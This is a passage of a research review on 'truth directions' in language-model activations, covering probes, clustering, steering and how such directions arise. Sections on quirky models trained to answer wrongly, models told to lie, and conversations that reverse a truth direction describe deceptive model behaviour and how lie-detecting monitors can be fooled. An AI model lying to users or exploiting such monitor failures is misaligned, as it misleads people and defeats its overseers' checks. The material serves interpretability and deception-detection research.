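| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-trained versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-trained version | 6 |

The table shows that the probes ranked negated statements backwards less often in more capable models, as we'd expect if the general direction became stronger relative to the polarity-sensitive one. It doesn't show that the probes were accurate on these statements, because an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success here.

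Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes alone could have produced the separation. On statements about animals, probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The separation therefore depended on what the model had learned in training.

### Directions that differ between tasks

The evidence looks different when the task is to judge a model's own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and maths. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict the marks from the activations at the end of each answer.

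Probes trained on one dataset usually did much worse on the others. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The main exception was the probes for two trivia datasets, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and also transferred well. When the researchers made each probe use as few of the activation's 3,584 numbers as possible, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 per cent of the numbers they used.

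The plot of the activations may matter more for clustering than the cosines do. Most datasets formed separate clusters, and the division between right and wrong answers was secondary. A clustering algorithm run on a mixed collection of answers would probably group them by kind of question first, as in the earlier example with cities and Spanish words.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines between directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. None exceeded 0.31 across five models. The directions were least similar in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the larger models tested, where no cosine was larger than 0.10 in absolute value. Larger models did not have more similar directions here, but no model tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

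Low cosines can be misleading, however. Ying and colleagues point out that activations vary much more along some directions than others, and that a difference between two probes has little effect if it lies where activations barely vary. Suppose one probe uses the direction (1, 3) and another uses (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the cosine weighted by variance is

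(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × −3) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91/109 = 0.83.

The two probes would rank most statements in a similar order. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is accurate on that data, another with closely matching scores will be accurate too. Still, the result shows why an ordinary cosine near zero is weak evidence that two tasks have nothing in common.

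Ying and colleagues propose that models have both general and specialised truth directions. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and judgements about ethical behaviour. Even where probes trained on one domain failed on another, a probe trained on all domains together did well on all of them. They therefore argue that a general direction may exist even when transfer fails, because training on one domain may not find it.

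That argument is sound, but the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction than it may appear. It was trained on labelled examples from every domain it was tested on, so it might have combined several narrow directions. Azizian and colleagues found that adding seven separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. But when they trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. The transfer between Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement is better evidence of a shared direction, because those probes were not trained on the domain they were tested on.

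### Whether layer, size and task reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement over negation comes from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on labelled statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0. Probes trained on the middle layers classified the negations well.

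The relative strength of the two truth directions changed at the same time. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional pattern reflects a stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth.

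Clustering the same statements at two layers could therefore produce opposite results for negations. Clustering at a later layer could still fail, because these percentages cover only truth-related variation, which the researchers had isolated using labels. Bürger and colleagues found that the two truth directions together accounted for more than 60 per cent of such variation but only about 10 per cent of the variation in the original activations.

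Model size seems to matter too. Marks and Tegmark found opposite directions in a 13-billion-parameter model but a common direction in a 70-billion-parameter model, and Bao and colleagues found fewer reversals in more capable models. Vicidomini's model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its polarity-sensitive direction dominated even in the middle layers. A larger model or a later layer might have produced a different top direction, but Vicidomini tested the mixed pairs on only this model.

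Layer and model size explain the differences between tasks less well, since Azizian and colleagues found similar results for three models, both at the last layer and three-quarters of the way through. The results may differ because the probes had to detect different things. A probe applied to "Paris is in France" classifies a finished claim, while a probe for a model's own answer may rely on how hard the question was or how the model reached the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Bao and colleagues found some transfer from simple statements to question answering.

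Difficulty also affects how well a probe transfers between statements that a model only reads. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on these claims, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Similarly, at layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements but did much worse on equations with two or three operations.

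In their plots, simple true and false statements formed clearly separate groups, while harder true and false statements were almost completely mixed. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But if the groups overlap this much even along a direction chosen using labels, an unlabelled method has little chance of separating them.

The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Such an instruction also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts with an instruction, but transferred only weakly without one.

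The evidence supports a shared direction for simple factual statements in the middle or later layers of fairly capable models, but not for questions that require several steps, which are often the hardest for people to label.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let several binary probes abstain on statements about invented places, medicines and words. Across 16 models, the probes still often confidently classified these statements as true or false.

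Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes to detect true statements, false statements and statements that were neither. They argue that if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the directions for true and false statements should have a cosine of −1. The directions were less opposed than that, especially for the probes that transferred best.

But adding a third category could cause this by itself. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on the first axis. Define the "true" direction as the difference between the true point and the average of the other two, which is (1.5, −0.5). The same rule gives (−1.5, −0.5) for the "false" direction. The cosine between these directions is −0.8, whereas exact opposites would give −1. The measured directions are therefore consistent with a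 single axis for truth and a separate one for unfamiliarity. Whether or not that explanation is right, dividing the statements into two groups would miss part of the structure.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements about fictional places and things, such as Gotham City. They measured the distance between kinds of statement by comparing the distributions of their activations on each dimension. A larger distance means one set of values would have to shift further to match the other. The table shows averages over 16 models.

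| Comparison | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| True and invented | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| True and fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

True statements were 4 to 10 times as far from fictional statements as from false ones. In a collection with many fictional statements, k-means with two groups might therefore put the fictional statements in one group and the true and false ones in the other. Some of the distance may come from wording, since the names in fictional statements had different letter patterns. But wording can't explain all of it, because the distance was greatest for cities, where the letter patterns differed least.

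Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between ordinary facts and facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". So even if fictional statements form a separate cluster, fiction could act like a topic, with true and false statements separated within the cluster along a less salient direction.

Invented statements are harder to notice because they lie much closer to the real ones. To measure how easily they could move the boundary, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. The model's activations stayed the same, but retraining changed the probe's classification of about 5 per cent of the city statements, 12 per cent of the medical ones and 41 per cent of the word definitions. Labelling fictional statements as true changed fewer than a tenth of the classifications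 in every subject.

Without labels, nothing would keep invented statements, which are neither true nor false, out of the "true" group. Running k-means with three groups instead of two would help only if the next most salient division separated these statements from the rest. In a collection that mixed facts with fiction, the third group might contain the fictional statements, while the invented ones stayed among the true and the false.

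## Tests that separate truth from what a speaker says

In most of the tests so far, the true statements were also those an honest speaker would make. A cluster that seems to contain true statements might therefore contain whatever the current speaker would say. To tell these apart, researchers have a speaker say false things and check whether the clusters match what the speaker says or what is true.

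How often the speaker should be wrong depends on when the researcher decides which group to call true. Suppose the activations group statements by what the speaker says. If the speaker is wrong about one statement in ten, the groups still match truth 90 per cent of the time, which looks like success. If the speaker is wrong about every statement, the groups match truth with the labels swapped, and a researcher who picks whichever labelling fits better will report 100 per cent accuracy. A new clustering therefore exposes the problem best when the speaker is wrong about half the time. A speaker who is always wrong is useful only for testing a direction whose sign was fixed beforehand, while the speaker was honest.

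### A prefix of absurd answers

Burns and colleagues made the first attempt in 2022. Before each task, they put seven questions with absurd answers, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that telescopes work by "eye beams". They hoped the models would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong while still representing the right answer internally.

The accuracy of the models' own answers hardly changed for five of the six models, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, while that of the top component of the differences fell from 78.8 to 76.7 per cent. The accuracy of a probe trained with labels stayed at about 90 per cent.

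These results came from UnifiedQA's encoder. In its decoder, which writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. So CCS seemed to follow the facts in the encoder but the output in the decoder.

Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect to the misleading prefix, so the misleading prefix may not have lowered accuracy by encouraging false answers. They suggest that the unfamiliar format may have been enough. On film reviews, the misleading prefix made words unrelated to sentiment, including many numbers, more probable than "positive" and "negative". The model seems to have been confused rather than consistently wrong, and it still answered most questions correctly. The test shows that CCS can be more accurate than a model's disrupted output, but not how CCS would perform on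 a model that reliably says false things. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test lying.

### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to be reliably wrong in one context. They wrote twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, each with the right answers and a second set of answers that follow a plausible but mistaken rule. In one set, for example, the mistaken rule is that a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. The models learn to give the right answers when the name "Alice" appears in the text and to follow the mistaken rule when "Bob" appears. They trained eight base models separately on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

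In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either the right answer or what the model is about to output, because the two are the same on her questions but differ on Bob's.

The measure of success was how much of the gap between two reference probes each probe closed. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts had 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, closing about three-quarters of the gap. These figures are averages over models and datasets, and all of the probes used contrast pairs.

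| Probe | Examples used to find the direction | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 |
| Labelled, difference between averages | Alice's easy questions | 0.72 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| Top component of the differences | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.15 |
| Top component of the differences | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.36 |

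Probes could still recover the truth from the middle layers when the model was about to give Bob's wrong answer. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's questions sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth, much as CCS did in UnifiedQA's decoder. Probes trained without labels rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. When they did badly on Bob's questions, they usually did badly on Alice's too.

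The last two rows matter most for clustering. Adding questions that nobody can answer made both methods much worse, although being able to learn from such questions is the appeal of an unlabelled method. The better results depended on training only on cases where the model was known to be truthful, and someone has to identify those cases. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

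Varied wording also hurt the unlabelled probes. For Mistral 7B, writing the questions in ten or more styles instead of one cut the share of the gap that CCS closed from 0.67 to −0.01, and the share that the top component closed from 0.59 to 0.06. The labelled logistic probe's share fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every text with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the share to 0.52 for CCS and 0.64 for the top component.

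Truth might be easier to find in these models than in a model that deceives for its own ends, for two reasons. First, some of Bob's rules require the right answer as a step. For example, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true total with its first digit raised by one, so the model may well calculate the true total first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the hemisphere rule needs no such step and the labelled logistic probe still closed 0.92 of the gap there. Second, each model was also trained to give Alice's right answers to the same kind of question, which may have kept the truth available in Bob's contexts.

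Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that only flags when the model is behaving unusually. It collects a probe's scores from every layer, learns their normal pattern from Alice's easy questions, and measures how far a new example lies from that pattern. It needs no examples of errors. With labelled probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method is nearly label-free when the scores come from CCS or the top component, and it still reached 0.90 with CCS and 0.91 with the top component.

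The detector did worse on questions about regional capitals, where the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes. Those questions also contained Bob's name, so the detector was not simply recognising it. The detector can flag an answer as possibly untrustworthy but can't identify the right answer, and it still needs examples on which the model is known to be honest.

### Instructions to lie

Instructing a model to lie is a more ordinary way to make it say false things. Long and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same statements with a prompt that told it to be honest, a neutral prompt, and a prompt that told it to be deceptive and to assess statements incorrectly. The table shows how often it judged the statements correctly under each prompt.

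| Statements | Neutral prompt (per cent) | Deceptive prompt (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, from templates | 97 | 10 |
| Negated, from templates | 94 | 32 |
| CommonClaim | 76 | 30 |
| CounterFact | 75 | 36 |

PCA also separated true from false city statements under the deceptive prompt, starting at about layer 8, as it had under ordinary instructions. It still did not separate true from false statements in CommonClaim or CounterFact.

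The groups could again reflect the word the model was about to output rather than the truth about cities, since a model that reverses nearly every answer when lying produces the same two groups either way. The probes have the same problem, because Long and colleagues trained a separate one for each prompt to predict the answer that prompt called for. The researchers suggest that the model preserves the facts and changes its answer in later layers. They could have tested this by finding a direction under the honest prompt and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one.

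They did find features that reversed, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Between layers 10 and 16, the average features under the deceptive prompt moved sharply away from those under the honest prompt, on both CommonClaim and cities. The honest and neutral prompts stayed close together throughout. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt.

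These features distinguish the prompts rather than the statements, so they might show that someone has told a model to lie, but not which of its statements are lies. If a collection mixed honest and deceptive prompts, clustering might well sort the texts by instruction instead of by truth.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) kept the wording the same. They compared the exact reply "I do not know the answer." from a model that knew the answer and from one that did not. Directions built from the difference between honest and deceptive role-play, without labelled lies, mostly failed on these replies. In Llama-3.3-70B, they did no better than random directions might. On lies about knowledge, such directions had mainly been tracking the wording of denials.

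### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction may also stop working within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated right from wrong answers to basic science questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, wrong answers to new questions scored higher along this direction than right ones.

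That direction might have represented the expected answer rather than the facts, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that stayed accurate on both ordinary and opposite-day examples. They then replayed prewritten conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the power of chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body, and ends by calling itself a god.

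The improved direction kept the right order for general science questions in both conversations, but the order reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy was still 95 per cent on general questions but had fallen from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. The results about chakras are easier to interpret because people dispute whether a model is conscious.

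Several variations suggest the role caused the change more than the subject did. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the order switched back and forth with the side it was taking. A science fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. The effect was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to it. The study covers few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions.

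The questions that reversed are a concern for anyone who wants to find a direction once and keep using it. If a monitor tested its direction during a conversation on a few known facts about science, the direction would pass but still label false claims about chakras as true. Those claims are what the conversation is about, so they are the ones the monitor most needs to check.

CCS was even less reliable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that were at least 90 per cent accurate on general questions before any conversation. After a conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions. The model still answered those questions correctly, so these directions matched neither the facts nor the role's answers.

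Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how the sentences before a claim affect the scores that probes give it. The probes generally took supporting and contradicting sentences into account, as they should if they measure truth given what the text has said. But sentences that should have made no difference often changed the scores too.

### The model's own view, or the truth in its current role

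The clusters may follow the model's own view, which stays the same whatever role the model is playing, or they may follow whatever counts as true in the current role or context. The results from the quirky models fit the first interpretation, at least in their middle layers. The Alice experiments with added opinions and the conversations about chakras fit the second.

Historical role-play also gives some support to the first reading. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses a probe trained on labelled statements to score falsehoods that a historical figure believed. A score of 0 matches the model's average for false statements, and 1 matches its average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the figure made it adopt the identity in 98 per cent of its answers but raised these scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the figure's false beliefs just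 14 per cent of the time.

Other kinds of training changed more than the role the model was performing. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in the test. If the probe responded only to the current role, its scores should also have shifted when the model played the historical figures. The role did have some effect. Scores changed more favourably for falsehoods that the figure believed than for comparable falsehoods that the figure would have rejected, although both kinds ended up with similar scores.

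Von Klinski and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model playing a character still encodes information about the ordinary assistant's view. When the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, earlier probes had AUROCs of 0.33 to 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a new probe on labelled simple facts, including questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that giving the true answer meant disobeying. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, and at least 0.90 on two other models.

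An older method in the same comparison, closer to paired-difference clustering, applies PCA to the differences between activations for the same statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be untruthful. Its AUROC was 0.82 with the character prompts, but only 0.07 when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. The main difference between its pairs apparently had more to do with following instructions than with truth.

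The new probe and the chakra results are hard to reconcile fully. Both directions came from training data that included instructions to answer wrongly, yet one still separated true from false when the role changed and the other reversed. The difference may be that von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions, while Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the model had apparently been making the false claims itself. Or a model may represent both its usual view and the role's view, in which case both readings are right about different directions. A labelled probe can be trained to find the model's usual view, but an unlabelled method will return whichever view is more salient, and the Alice experiments suggest that this is often the role's.

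One could test whether a particular cluster reflects truth or what a speaker says by finding the direction without labels on plain statements, fixing its sign there, and then applying it unchanged while the model plays a role. This test would need three kinds of statement.

| Statement | Usual view of the model | View of the role | Score if the direction follows the usual view | Score if it follows the role | Score if it follows the facts |
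|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accepts | Rejects | High | Low | High |
| False | Rejects | Accepts | Low | High | Low |
| False | Accepts | Rejects | High | Low | Low |

The first two rows separate the role from the other two explanations. The third uses the model's own mistakes to separate its usual view from the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues left out questions the model got wrong, because they wanted to recover knowledge it had been shown to have. The full test would also have to include long conversations, and vary which answer is more probable and which one follows the instructions. The first reading would be right about a direction if it kept scoring statements by the model's usual view under all these conditions, and the second would be right if the scores reversed whenever the role called for a different answer. None of these studies ran the full test on a direction found without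 labels.

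## Changing activations, and studying how a truth direction forms in training

Clustering can show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but it can't show that the model uses that information, and use is one of the conditions for a belief-like state. To test for use, a researcher changes an activation while the model processes the statement, without changing the text, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the model now treats the statement differently.

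### Swapping one city for another

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements about cities, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the model on the same text with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and stored the activations. They then reran the Chicago text many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one from the Toronto text. They recorded how much each replacement raised the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE".

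Swaps had a large effect in three places. At the city's name, the activation probably represents which city it is. At the end of the text, it represents the answer, since converting it directly into a next word gives "true" or "TRUE". The third place was the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model stores the statement's truth there, which is why they used the full stop for their plots. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the full stop had this role for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

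A swap replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it carries over everything that differs between the two texts, including how closely the model associates the city with Canada. It therefore shows where the model stores information that affects its answer, but not what that information is.

### Pushing activations along a direction

A narrower test changes the activations along a single direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They added it to false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it from true ones, then measured the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises it to 0.1 for the false ones. The effect is then (0.1 + 0.6)/(0.8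 + 0.6) = 0.5. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the altered false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones TRUE.

The table shows the effects for directions found from other kinds of text. "Difference of averages" is the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. For the texts without factual claims, it runs from improbable to probable endings.

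| Texts used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression (labelled) | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages (labelled) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS (unlabelled) | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
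| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression (labelled) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages (labelled) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS (unlabelled) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Probable and improbable endings, no factual claims | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable endings, no factual claims | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

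CCS did about as well as logistic regression, with a larger effect in four of the eight comparisons and a smaller one in three, so the lack of labels doesn't seem to have reduced its effect. Both methods usually had less effect than the difference of averages, although all three classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

Adding a direction that sorts statements perfectly to an activation can change other features as well as truth. Suppose truth adds 1 or −1 to the first number in an activation, and an unrelated feature adds the same varying amount, f, to both numbers. True statements lie at (1 + f, f) and false ones at (−1 + f, f). The direction (1, −1) sorts them perfectly, because f cancels. But adding (1, −1) to a false statement gives (f, f − 1), which is a true statement with the other feature lowered by 1. The average true activation minus the average false one is (2, 0),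 and adding that changes only truth. Marks and Tegmark describe this kind of interference as a weakness of logistic regression, and it might affect CCS too.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction from texts without factual claims classified truth poorly overall, yet it moved false statements by 0.70, close to the 0.77 for a direction found from affirmative city statements. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. A change to the activations that only made a statement seem more probable could therefore look like a move towards truth. The negated Spanish statements would have been a better test, because the more likely statements there are not generally the true ones.

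### Mixed results in later tests

In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing activations along differences between averages switched the True or False label in almost all cases, except in Qwen models. Making a model answer questions correctly is harder. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along several truth directions and measured the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while general directions lowered it by about 7 per cent. A general direction may therefore be useful for detecting truth even if the model does not use it to produce answers. However, the questions were all factual, and the general directions also reflected data about flattering users with false answers, which may have made these directions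 less suitable for the questions.

The pushes had almost no effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that pushes along a direction for correctness changed few answers, mostly on the same handful of borderline questions, and that pushing forwards or backwards had similar effects. This is unsurprising, since a single direction can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. Judging a given statement is therefore a better test of a truth direction than answering an open question.

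### Several directions that change the answer

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for groups of directions that all change a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. They trained directions to produce "Yes" when added to the activations for a false statement, to produce "No" when removed from those for a true one, and to leave responses to unrelated instructions almost unchanged. The directions in each group were at right angles to one another. A cone contains every mixture of these directions that uses no negative weights, so they also tested 64 random mixtures from each cone.

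The table gives the percentage of truthful answers that became untruthful, by the number of directions in the cone.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

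So in the larger models, at least five directions can change the answer. A method that returns only one, as PCA and CCS usually do, could miss most of them.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that truth has several dimensions, but they found no meaning for the individual directions. In Gemma-2-9B, one direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of averages, and the others had cosines within a hundred-millionth of zero. Unrelated directions in a space this large typically have cosines with a magnitude of around 0.02, so such exact right angles probably come from the search procedure rather than the model.

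The training target is a bigger problem, because a direction that means "answer yes" would satisfy the two conditions about true and false statements. It might also pass the check on unrelated instructions, since tasks such as rewriting a text rarely call for "yes" or "no". When their output was unrestricted, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions don't seem tied to particular English words. But a general direction for affirming or denying would also produce those answers.

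### What else a successful push could change

Follow-up questions could distinguish between these explanations. For example, a researcher could shift the model's activations for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" towards "true", then ask the model three questions about the statement.

| Question | Usual answer | If the push changes truth | If it favours the word "yes" | If it favours saying that one agrees |
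|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you disagree with the statement? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Which currency does a visitor to Chicago need? | US dollars | Canadian dollars | US dollars | US dollars |

The main experiments of Marks and Tegmark and of Yu, Bulusu and colleagues used only judgements like the one in the first row. Marks and Tegmark's evidence is stronger because they found their directions from bare statements, without asking for a label. Those directions are therefore less likely to represent the upcoming word "TRUE", though they could still represent agreement or likelihood.

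A model's preference for a word can be separate from its tendency to agree or disagree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in English, models tended to reply "no" whether this meant agreement or disagreement. A model can also agree with whatever a user believes, regardless of the facts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction for changing agreement overlapped almost equally with the activations for this kind of agreement and those for agreement with facts.

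*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a control that would also suit experiments that add truth directions. The paper added directions for various concepts to a model's activations. To check that this did not simply make the model more likely to say "yes", it added the same directions during unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

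Adding a direction might also strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, subtracted activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, and added the resulting direction to Gemma-3-4B's activations. On questions about social bias and safety, this pushed the model towards whichever answer it had initially given more probability, whether right or wrong. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model gave more probability, and these probes still selected right answers on new questions. Directions labelled "correct" may therefore partly represent "the answer this model would give". That would also fit the weak effects that Ying and colleagues saw on questions the model got wrong.

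### False statements that occur together

How a direction forms during training is further evidence about what it represents. Bao and colleagues found perfect separation, but it disappeared when they replaced the model's weights with random ones. Training must therefore create the separation, even though the training text has no truth labels.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that the direction forms because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one falsehood can then predict the rest of the text better by expecting more falsehoods. Their evidence comes from the news articles described earlier. Only 2.09 per cent of the definitely labelled event mentions were false, but pairs of false mentions were about twice as common as expected by chance.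 The share of false mentions also varied 23 per cent more between articles than if they were scattered at random.

To see whether this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial texts. Each text has four parts: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are right. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has read "France, Rome" should therefore stop expecting "British" after "Churchill". If there are very many possible attributes, tracking truth improves the prediction of the last one by

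−ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The gain is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

A simplified version of their model shows how a truth direction could arise. In it, an activation contains a constant 1, a number for "Paris" and a number for "Rome". The model has memorised which city goes with which country, so reading "France" adds 1 to the Paris number and reading "Italy" adds 1 to the Rome number. Reading an attribute ("Paris" or "Rome") subtracts 1 from its own number.

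| Text | Activation | First number after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| France, Rome | (1, 1, −1) | 0.58 |
| Italy, Paris | (1, −1, 1) | 0.58 |

In the true texts, the expected and observed attributes cancel. The false activations lie on opposite sides of the true ones, so no direction separates true from false before rescaling. Language models routinely rescale their activations, and afterwards the first number alone separates true from false. Rescaling also makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true statement.

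### The stages of learning

A one-layer model trained on texts that were 99 per cent true learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and predicted the right attribute even after a false statement. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement. The direction formed later when 99.9 per cent of the texts were true, and did not form when all of them were.

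Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order in small models trained on ordinary sentences from CounterFact, grouped in pairs where both sentences were true or both were false. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people worked, so this doesn't show that one direction would form for many types of fact.

They also tested larger models trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences, Llama-3-8B gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to raise this probability again. This fits the hypothesis, but the false sentences would also affect a model that was only imitating an unreliable writer.

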